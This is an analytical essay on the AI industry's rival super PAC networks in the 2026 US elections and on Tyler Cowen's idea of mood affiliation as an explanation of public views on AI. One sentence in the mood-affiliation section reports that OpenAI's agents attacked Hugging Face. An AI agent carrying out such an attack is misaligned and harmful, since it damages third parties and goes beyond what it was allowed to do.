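Leading the Future started in August 2025. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Its main donors are a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also backs the group.

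The main committee passes its money to other committees, including Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In October 2026 the network added Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs advertisements about AI policy and does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, funds a Democratic super PAC, a Republican one and a bipartisan one. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. That condition may not matter much, because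 a gift that pays for the nonprofit's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. The public does not know who most of the other donors are.

Both networks ran ads supporting Trump's politics for some voters and ads opposing them for others. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's committees praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran ads on both sides. None of the ads Koltai describes mentioned AI.

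### Punishing one candidate to warn the rest

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favoured strict rules for crypto, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It campaigned on whatever mattered to local voters and didn't mention crypto. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to do the same with AI.

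The method depends on deterring other politicians. Spending $10 million to defeat one candidate is a poor bargain if it changes only one vote in Congress. But if the defeat persuades 50 other members not to sponsor a bill, the network has spent $200,000 per member, and it may never have to spend the money again.

For this to work, politicians have to believe that the money caused the defeat. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht argued in April 2026 that this was already doubtful in the case of Alex Bores, Leading the Future's first target, because the attacks had raised his profile and brought him donations. Leicht expected people to keep disputing the attacks' effect even if Bores lost. A politician might then conclude that annoying the AI industry was an easy way to get publicity and campaign money.

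### The Bores primary

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democratic congressman. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's first two ads supported Gober and attacked Bores.

In January the network ran an ad about Bores's old job at Palantir, whose software helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement carry out deportations. According to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*, current and former Palantir employees called the ad deceptive because the company had much less to do with deportations when Bores worked there. One of Palantir's founders was backing the group behind the ad, a connection that Democrats who disliked the company would probably not have guessed.

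Think Big eventually spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's committees spent about $13.2 million supporting him, according to totals from Federal Election Commission records in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). NDTV Profit reports the amounts as $8 million and $15 million. Sledge's analysis of the same records gives a combined $21.3 million, which fits the lower figure for Public First. The higher figure may include spending that the group did not have to report as campaign advertising.

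Bores lost on 23 June. With 85 per cent of votes counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1 per cent, Bores had 35 and Jack Schlossberg had 11. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg backed spent $10 million to help him. Bores's allies spent more than Leading the Future, but less than Leading the Future and Lasher's allies combined.

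The ads may have lost Bores the four points he needed. But without them Public First might not have spent $13 million on him, and he would have had less chance to present himself as the AI industry's enemy. He said afterwards that the network's spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

OpenAI's employees objected strongly to the part their president, Brockman, played in the race. In September he backed out of a second donation of $25 million. In a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he told staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction". In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. His departure damaged the network's claim to represent both parties more than its budget, since he had given only $500,000.

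By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, about $2.3 million of it on competitive races, and still had $34 million. Public First had spent $1.1 million. A campaign finance researcher told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future explained its low spending by saying that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. It had concentrated on primaries since March, before Bores lost, so unpopularity can't be the only reason. But it would probably have spent more of the $34 million if it had been confident that voters would welcome its involvement.

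### Why the totals conflict

Koltai and Scripps News say that Leading the Future received $125 million, but the donations that Transformer lists from FEC filings total about $75 million. The larger number matches the group's announcements and may include pledges or gifts to its nonprofit.

The spending totals differ for similar reasons. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures, payments for messages that support or oppose federal candidates. NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million. A broader count can include staff, state elections and advertisements about policy. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, but in the filings Koltai examined, its nonprofit had passed only about $24 million to the three super PACs, and much of the rest may never appear in federal records.

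The reports on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, disagree even about a single race.

| Reported support for Graham | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $1.19 million | Citation Needed, early October | American Mission |
| $2.29 million | Citation Needed, before the election | American Mission and a crypto super PAC |
| $2.51 million | Transformer, 1 December | Building the Future |
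| More than $4.1 million | NDTV Profit, after the election | Leading the Future's network |
| $4.8 million | UA.News, after the election | American Mission and Building the Future |
| $5.2 million | Citation Needed, 22 November | American Mission and Building the Future |

Most of these figures are compatible. Building the Future began advertising only in mid-October, so the early counts do not include it, and some later counts omit either that committee or the last few payments. The best total for the network is $5.2 million, of which American Mission must have spent about $2.7 million.

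The FEC's page on Graham, *GRAHAM, DARLINE*, may show a much lower total than the two trackers, which also include later spending. According to the page, its totals cover only the regular quarterly, monthly and semi-annual reports, not the reports that committees must file within 24 or 48 hours of large late payments.

Even complete totals may not show who made the ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group. The group alleges that American Mission and Think Big sent over 90 per cent of their spending to two companies that registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

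### Forty-one out of 48

In November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported (85 per cent) won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 (59 per cent) won. These success rates are weak evidence of which network had more influence.

Suppose a donor backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 30 per cent chance. About 41 of the 48 should win even if the donor's money has no effect. Leading the Future backed many likely winners. Fox News reports that the group supported Senate front-runners in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma who already had Trump's endorsement. By late September the two networks had spent a combined $52.6 million on safe seats, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Common Dreams.

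A safe seat can still have a close primary, and money could have decided some of those, but a big win doesn't show that money decided the race. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a Leading the Future committee spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. "I got crushed," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Given the margin, he would probably have lost without the ads.

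The Democratic wave skewed the results in the competitive races. Leading the Future's Republicans lost in South Carolina, North Carolina and Montana, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in the primary, won a hard race in Florida. Public First also did better with Democrats than with Republicans. If both networks did well with the party that was winning nationally, their money may have made little difference in November. Graham lost despite $5 million in support, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

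The success rates also leave out the most expensive race. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores does not count as a victory because the network opposed him but did not support Lasher.

If the network hoped to keep the legislators behind state AI laws out of Congress, it mostly failed. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's law, both won with Public First's help. The network's opponents have also started to copy its method. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded in June with money from tech workers, spent more than $1 million on campaigns against the California congressman Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, who both lost.

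### The promise to act regardless of party

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz promised to judge politicians only by whether they supported startups. Two years later they gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Leading the Future received $50 million of the founders' money and divided its spending less unevenly. These are the FEC-based totals from Citation Needed and its page *Networks*, in millions of dollars:

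| | Leading the Future, July | Leading the Future, November | Public First, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 7.2 | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| For Republicans | 9.3 | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| Against Democrats | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Against Republicans | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Leading the Future moved towards Republicans late in the campaign, and Graham probably accounts for more than half of the increase. Earlier, the three candidates it had helped most were all Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, and Ritchie Torres in New York.

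Favouring Republicans does not in itself break the promise, but the promise would be easier to believe if the network had also opposed one, since several Republicans want binding rules on AI.

Leading the Future supported one of them, Jay Obernolte, in his California primary. He later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is stricter than the RAISE Act in several ways. The network chose him before he published the bill, so it may not have known how strict the bill would be. But Obernolte wanted federal law to override state law, and Bores had written a state law. The network's choices are more consistent with a preference for federal over state law than with a general opposition to safety rules.

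### Polarisation, restraint or access

Three common accounts of what the money did are that it drove the parties apart on AI, that it kept them closer together by supporting both, and that it mainly bought access to people in power.

The first has a problem with dates. Republicans promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's order, and the House voted in May 2025 for the ban on enforcing state AI laws, but Leading the Future did not exist until that August. Most of its ads did not mention the AI dispute, so they could hardly have taught voters which side their party was on. The ads may have increased general hostility between the parties, because they praised one candidate for fighting MAGA and another for belonging to it.

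The money's effect on Democratic politicians is easier to see. Greg Casar said progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby that many of them campaign against. A Democrat who accepts the network's help now risks attacks from the left. This reaction to the donors, rather than anything their ads said, could push the parties apart on AI.

Support for both parties may have limited the damage. The Republicans Public First supported included Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. McAdams, one of the Democrats whom Leading the Future helped most, wants "federal guardrails". Politicians like these could work together on a bill. But they already held moderate views or sat on useful committees, so any common ground may have existed before the networks supported them.

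The overall totals can also make the giving look more balanced than it was. The New York Times found that the networks' four main super PACs had spent $28 million for Democrats and nearly $19 million for Republicans. But about $13 million of the Democratic money went to Bores, and the other Democrats together received less than the Republicans.

The best explanation for the choice of safe seats is access, since a likely winner needs little help but may remember it. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, was one of Public First's largest beneficiaries. CNBC (2026) describes the spending of both sides as a bet on influencing bills in Congress.

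Because of the filibuster, a donor also needs the support of fewer senators to block a bill than to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation about this after the election. Many of the Republicans the network supported hold safe seats. But most of them would probably have opposed strict rules even without the money, and nobody can yet compare their votes with those of similar members who received none.

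Donations are also not the only way to gain access to the administration. Brockman gave another $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*, and he signed the White House Accord in September. Anthropic also signed it, although it had quarrelled with the administration and funded the other side's campaign.

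Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. If the network was trying to buy his position, it failed on the subject it cared about most. His choice also does not fit the first account, since he was a Republican with the industry's support and sided with the states. His predecessor, Ron DeSantis, had already proposed such rules, and by 2026 they were popular with both Republican and Democratic voters.

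The case is weaker evidence against the claim about access. Donalds may still listen to the network's objections when Florida's legislators work out what the rules require. A softer definition or a longer deadline could be worth far more than $2 million to an AI company, and campaign finance records would not show whether the donation influenced the change.

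## Mood affiliation and other explanations of where people stand

Party and money only partly explain where people stand on AI. Many people with no stake in an AI company and little interest in politics still feel strongly about AI, and their feelings may determine which arguments they believe. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, calls this "mood affiliation".

### Cowen's idea and its critics

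Cowen named mood affiliation in a 2011 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *The fallacy of mood affiliation*. In his view, people are often "first choosing a mood or attitude, and then finding the disparate views which match". They then justify the views by the mood. Someone who has chosen to be optimistic about economic growth, for example, will take the optimistic side of several questions that should be answered separately.

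One of Cowen's examples of mood affiliation is a person who knows that air and water have become cleaner and so plays down well-supported accounts of particular environmental problems. Another is a person who sees politics as a war on the poor and resists any suggestion that poor people cause some of their own difficulties. Cowen recommends bringing up "predatory borrowing" in a conversation about predatory lending to see how people react.

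Bryan Caplan recognised himself in Cowen's environmental example. In *An Urgent Defense of Optimism* (Bet On It), he admits to an urgent feeling that somebody should answer the pessimists, but argues that the evidence supports him, because people would be extinct or back in the Stone Age if predicted disasters had often come true. He therefore doubts new predictions of doom without studying each one.

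This is a reasonable response to routine alarm, but it doesn't help much in judging rare dangers. Even if one in a thousand predictions of extinction were correct, the record so far could look the same, because nobody would survive to record the correct one.

Caplan makes a better argument in *The Meaning of Mood*, on Bet On It. He says some moods are symptoms of error and others of accuracy, so a stranger's mood is a clue to how far to trust them. A reasonable person who came to believe fossil fuels were a grave danger would be sad, and also grateful for what the fuels had done. Caplan becomes suspicious of a campaigner who shows neither feeling.

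Someone who thinks that AI could cure diseases but might also kill millions should likewise regret the cures lost to a delay. Someone who wants to press ahead should be sorry for the people who will lose their jobs. But campaigners and investors often don't mention their regrets in public because they want to persuade people. Caplan calls his rule fallible and asks his readers for research on whether mood and accuracy are correlated.

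David Henderson, writing for Econlib, thinks Cowen found a real fallacy but described it wrongly. He says that people rarely choose their moods, and that three of Cowen's four examples concern people who have already reached a conclusion, perhaps on good evidence, and then dismiss whatever contradicts it. He would call this the "confirming evidence" fallacy. A reader replied that mood could come first and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that supports one's opinion, could follow. A general fear of technology might turn someone against nuclear power, and confirmation bias would then keep them opposed to it.

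Henderson is right about the examples. In the environmental one, the person starts from the fact that pollution has fallen, not from a mood. As with sorting and party cues, only repeated surveys of the same people could show whether the mood or the belief came first.

### Telling the explanations apart

Mood could explain a person's position on AI, but they might also have weighed the arguments, followed their party's leaders or sought to protect their income. Party loyalty, money and mood can all lead people to judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

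The explanations make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change:

| What mainly drives the person | A party leader changes sides | The person stands to gain from the opposite policy | Strong evidence arrives against their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Keeps the view, unless the leader gives a new reason | Keeps the view | Changes the view |
| Party cue | Follows the leader | Keeps the view | Waits to see what the leader says |
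| Material interest | Keeps the view | Changes the view | Changes only if the evidence affects the gain |
| Motivated reasoning | Finds reasons to agree, if loyal to the leader | Finds reasons for the profitable view | Looks for faults in the evidence |
| Mood affiliation | Keeps the view and may turn on the leader | Keeps the view | Interprets the evidence to suit the mood |

Suppose that Trump, who has called the dangers of AI a hoax, endorsed compulsory audits. Most Republican voters would soon support audits too if they had been following his cue, but many would be annoyed with him if they had opposed audits because they felt hopeful about technology.

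Real events usually change several things at once. OpenAI asked for national regulation two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was new evidence of danger, but it also changed the company's interests by exposing it to lawsuits and angry legislators. An outsider can't tell from the timing whether the evidence or the interests mattered more.

Unlike the other explanations, mood affiliation predicts that if a person's mood about AI changes, their views on several unrelated questions will change with it. For example, someone whose mood darkened after the Hugging Face attack might have become more hostile to data centres, although the attack had nothing to do with electricity bills.

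### Moods among optimists and critics

An optimist commits Cowen's fallacy when he rejects a claim about AI because "doomers" make it. A common sign is that he argues against a more extreme proposal than the one made, such as a ban on AI when somebody has only suggested that developers should report serious incidents. Trump's talk of a hoax might come from such a mood, but it might equally be a sincere judgement or a way of pleasing donors.

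Critics make the same mistake when they accept weak claims because they dislike the industry. Danco (2025), in *Builders, Solvers and Cynics*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, makes fun of people who complain that AI is "draining every freshwater lake". The complaint is false if taken literally, but a data centre could still strain the water supply of a dry county, depending on how it cools its machines and how much water others use. A critic who repeats the biggest number she has seen without asking where the water comes from is judging by mood, and so is an optimist who hears the line about lakes and concludes that every complaint about water is nonsense.

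Many Americans have a strong mood about AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. When asked which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI, 36 per cent chose "a big threat", 35 per cent "concerning", 21 per cent "intriguing" and 8 per cent "exciting". Several respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry, and one wrote that AI was "the ruination of the entire world".

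One father said he hated everything about AI because he believed ChatGPT had turned his teenage daughter against her family. If his account is accurate, his mood followed from an experience. He would commit the fallacy of mood affiliation only if he then believed every bad story about data centres or chip exports because of that experience.

### Cowen on the risk from AI

Cowen applied some of these ideas to AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He writes that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology. He thinks AI will end that, and that hardly anyone is psychologically ready. He dismisses almost all the reactions he has seen, including those of the optimists, as "copes".

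He argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to, so nobody can foresee the results of AI. He therefore considers every specific scenario, including extinction, a distant possibility. He thinks people who keep arguing about the subject grow gloomier because destruction is easier to picture than a complicated world that holds together. In his view, the old stability is ending whatever Americans do, and if they hold back, China may develop advanced AI first. He concludes that "we should take the plunge". He still supports research on making AI controllable and has helped fund some of it.

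Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine" without an argument. He imagines a hundred-mile alien starship on its way to Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, would not make the danger 1 per cent, because the items need not be equally likely. He also argues that history does not settle the question. Past inventions have not wiped out humanity, but more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones, and anyone who relies on one of these comparisons has to explain why it is better than the other.

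Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and complains that "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. His own rule for total uncertainty, which is to give a statement 50 per cent if you know nothing about it, is not much better. Under that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50 per cent, although at most one of them can be true.

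In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner reports Cowen's complaint that Alexander and others had ignored China and had not reasoned from history. Aschenbrenner considers China and draws on history in his own argument. He agrees that the United States must stay ahead, but compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons, which came close to going off by accident several times in the Cold War, and argues that a country that builds advanced AI needs to be sure it can control it. He estimates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe over 20 years, and wants a crash programme of research, with independent auditors to check powerful models before release. He also notes that Cowen had said a year earlier that nobody could predict progress in AI, when some people were predicting it correctly.

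That last point is suggestive, though someone can be good at forecasting AI's capabilities and bad at predicting whether it will be dangerous. Aschenbrenner's main argument is harder for Cowen to answer, because Aschenbrenner accepts that there is no going back and still finds something to do about safety. Cowen's essay gives reasons against stopping AI, but very few against testing it.

Cowen has also placed the burden of proof on people who fear AI. According to EconTalk's description of *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that they must make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power. One can defend placing the burden of proof there on the grounds Adam Thierer gives, but doing so goes beyond agnosticism, which would favour neither side.

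A critic could accuse Cowen of mood affiliation. Cowen asks what kind of civilisation lacks the self-confidence to face more intelligence, which is an appeal to a mood, and Caplan had already teased him for a love of ambiguity and contrarianism. This doesn't refute the essay, because Cowen may be drawn to uncertainty by temperament and still be right that AI is unpredictable. Alexander's starship example is a stronger objection because it challenges the step from uncertainty to safety, whatever Cowen's mood. Caplan says that anyone with the time and expertise to check a claim should look at the facts and forget the moods.

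### Camps and labels

Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" let people guess a speaker's views from their general mood about AI instead of examining each view. The guesses are often wrong. Aschenbrenner fears a catastrophe, but he is optimistic about AI in general and thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little. Alexander's estimate of the risk is more than six times as high as Aschenbrenner's, though Alexander's has no time limit. "Doomer" could cover both of them, as well as people who want to stop AI altogether.

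In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Bristow and Thorburn (2023) saw camps of this kind forming that year. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but it infuriated many researchers who study AI's existing harms. Bristow and Thorburn call the two sides "Ethics" and "Alignment", which are roughly Arnold and Toner's ethicists and doomers. They describe a stereotype of each side, but tell readers short of time to skip to the part that debunks the stereotypes.

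Bristow and Thorburn think the main real disagreement between the groups is over how likely AI is to escape human control. People who agree on that may still disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, or whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. They cite Cowen as someone whose combination of views fits neither stereotype.

They warn that once everyone has joined a camp, "surprising validators" disappear: people who can persuade their own side because they don't usually agree with the other side. A Republican who wants audits is more useful to supporters of AI safety regulation than another Democrat, but only while other Republicans still see him as one of them.

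"Accelerationist" is no more precise, since some voters evidently want faster permits but feel no duty to advance AI. Toscano and Stone use the term for the worldview of David Sacks, who was then Trump's AI adviser. They showed people quotations from Sacks and Marc Andreessen without naming the speakers. Thirty-five per cent agreed with Sacks that government should clear away red tape and make it easy to build AI infrastructure, and 21 per cent disagreed. Thirty-two per cent agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 per cent disagreed.

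Danco's essay for Andreessen Horowitz sorts people into three groups, two of them taken from Thomas Sowell's 1987 book *A Conflict of Visions*. "Builders" respect the practical wisdom that people accumulate through trial and error. "Solvers", such as planners and regulators, believe that well-informed people can fix the world's problems. Danco adds "Cynics", who are terrified of looking gullible and can't bear anything new and unresolved. He includes "AI Doomerism" among the ideas that appeal to them. Drawing on Freud, he suggests that Cynics are hostile because they feel inauthentic and so accuse others of being inauthentic.

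He offers no survey or experiment to support this, and it is hard to see how a critic could disprove it, since an angry denial would look like more projection. It also fits the best-known worriers badly. Several of the main people behind GPT-3 are builders by any ordinary standard, yet Aschenbrenner points out that they left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Danco says that what matters is whether a person can tolerate uncertainty, but many supporters of safety rules argue from uncertainty and want models tested because nobody knows what the next one will do.

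Danco's firm has invested in AI, and its opponents often attribute its optimism to those investments. Outsiders can at least check the investments, unlike a subconscious feeling of guilt.

### Experiments on party and AI

The best way to measure the effect of a party cue is to vary the cue in an experiment. Researchers could describe a law on outside audits, then tell some people that Trump supports it, others that leading Democrats do, and the rest nothing about who supports it. No published experiment appears to have done this for an AI safety law, and no study appears to have measured mood affiliation on AI under that name.

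Toscano and Stone asked people whether a candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate, and chose the candidate's party and position at random. Candidates of both parties gained support by promising to make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates lost support if they favoured federal limits on state AI laws, even among Republican-leaning voters.

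Trump supported such limits, so these voters were not simply copying him. But the question did not mention him, and some may not have known his position. Other Republican leaders, including Ron DeSantis, were defending state laws at the time. The experiment shows how a position affects support for a candidate, but testing party cues would require measuring how a leader's stance affects support for the position. Toscano and Stone's anonymous quotations have a similar gap. Sixty per cent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo about moral discernment in building AI, but there was no version with his name on it for comparison.

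In a related experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, to see whether partisans would excuse their own side. It also asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. Among 1,477 people who rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic one, 41 per cent said yes. The stories about deception may have raised that figure, but it is still a large share for a policy that most Republican politicians would reject.

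Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment in August in which participants think about either their economic group or their cultural group before answering questions on AI. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of technology. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences between the groups' reactions, about half a standard deviation, so a smaller effect could exist even if it finds none.

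*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) tries to separate the influence of leaders from differences in how partisans handle information. It asks about a novel vaccine, so people can't fall back on an old opinion. Now is a good time to run the same kind of test on AI policies, because many of them are nearly as unfamiliar to voters. Once people know which side their party is on, it will be harder to form a group that has received no cue.

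The study closest to a test of mood affiliation is probably *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). The researchers described AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans either positively or negatively and measured the effect on their beliefs and policy preferences. A test of mood affiliation would add questions about subjects the text did not cover, such as military AI. If a gloomy paragraph about energy also made people more worried about those subjects, mood would be a likely reason.

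### A test for clustering

Researchers could also use surveys to look for mood affiliation without running an experiment. A survey could ask four largely unrelated questions: whether developers may publish open models, whether American companies may sell advanced chips to China, whether children may use companion chatbots, and whether frontier developers must guard against catastrophe. If people's answers correlate more strongly than their shared premises can explain, something else must connect them.

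Some of the connection between people's positions is logical. A person who thinks powerful AI would help America's enemies has a reason to oppose both open models and chip sales. A libertarian may want government to stay out of all four issues on principle rather than from mood. Researchers would therefore also have to ask about people's premises, such as how capable they expect AI to become and how much they trust companies and government.

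Here is an invented example with 1,000 people, one premise and two policies: compulsory safety tests for frontier models and a ban on companion chatbots for children.

| Group | Number who support each policy | Number expected to support both |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who distrust AI companies | 400 | 320 |
| 500 who trust AI companies | 200 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that, within each group, people's answers on the two policies are independent. If the survey found 500 people who supported both, trust in companies would explain 400 of them, leaving 100 unexplained. The researchers could then repeat the calculation separately for Democrats and Republicans. If the extra 100 disappeared, party would be the likely explanation. If they remained, and were mostly people who were pessimistic about subjects far from AI, mood would look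 more likely. A premise the survey hadn't covered could still be responsible.

Combinations of beliefs that seem to conflict would be more revealing. Some critics say that AI is useless hype and also that it will take everyone's job. Some optimists say that AI will decide which country dominates the world and also that it is too harmless to need safety tests. Either pair can be reconciled with some effort, since an employer might foolishly replace good workers with a bad program, and a decisive technology might be safe if the right people control it. But if many people held such pairs without any such explanation, that would be good evidence that they had started from a mood.

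Existing surveys offer a few hints. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the answers fell into four patterns, which predicted the policies people wanted and correlated with their politics. In the most hopeful pattern, people expected AI to help workers and give consumers lower prices and better products. In the most fearful, they expected companies to replace workers to save money, and consumers to suffer as well.

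A bad mood would produce the fearful pattern, since lower labour costs tend to reduce prices. But someone who thinks a few powerful companies will keep the savings can consistently believe both halves of the pattern. Asking people about competition would help distinguish these two explanations.

Other results fit party positions better than mood affiliation. In a survey by Hatz and colleagues, Democratic local officials supported bias audits, robot taxes and immigration reform for AI developers more than Republican officials did. Someone who simply disliked AI would be unlikely to want more people to come and build it, so the Democrats' answers look more like their party's usual positions on business and immigration.

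Democrats have also been more favourable to AI than Republicans when the alternative was offshoring, which means moving work abroad. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada to react to job losses and price changes from either AI or offshoring. According to the summary *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*, people preferred AI on the whole, and American Democrats did so most strongly. They may just have disliked offshoring more than other people did, but their answers don't fit a fixed hostility to AI.

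Researchers need to repeat their questions as events unfold to see whether moods, parties or premises change first. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a plan by Magistro to survey 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months. Each survey takes four minutes and covers AI at work, so other surveys would be needed to ask about chips, chatbots and catastrophic risks.
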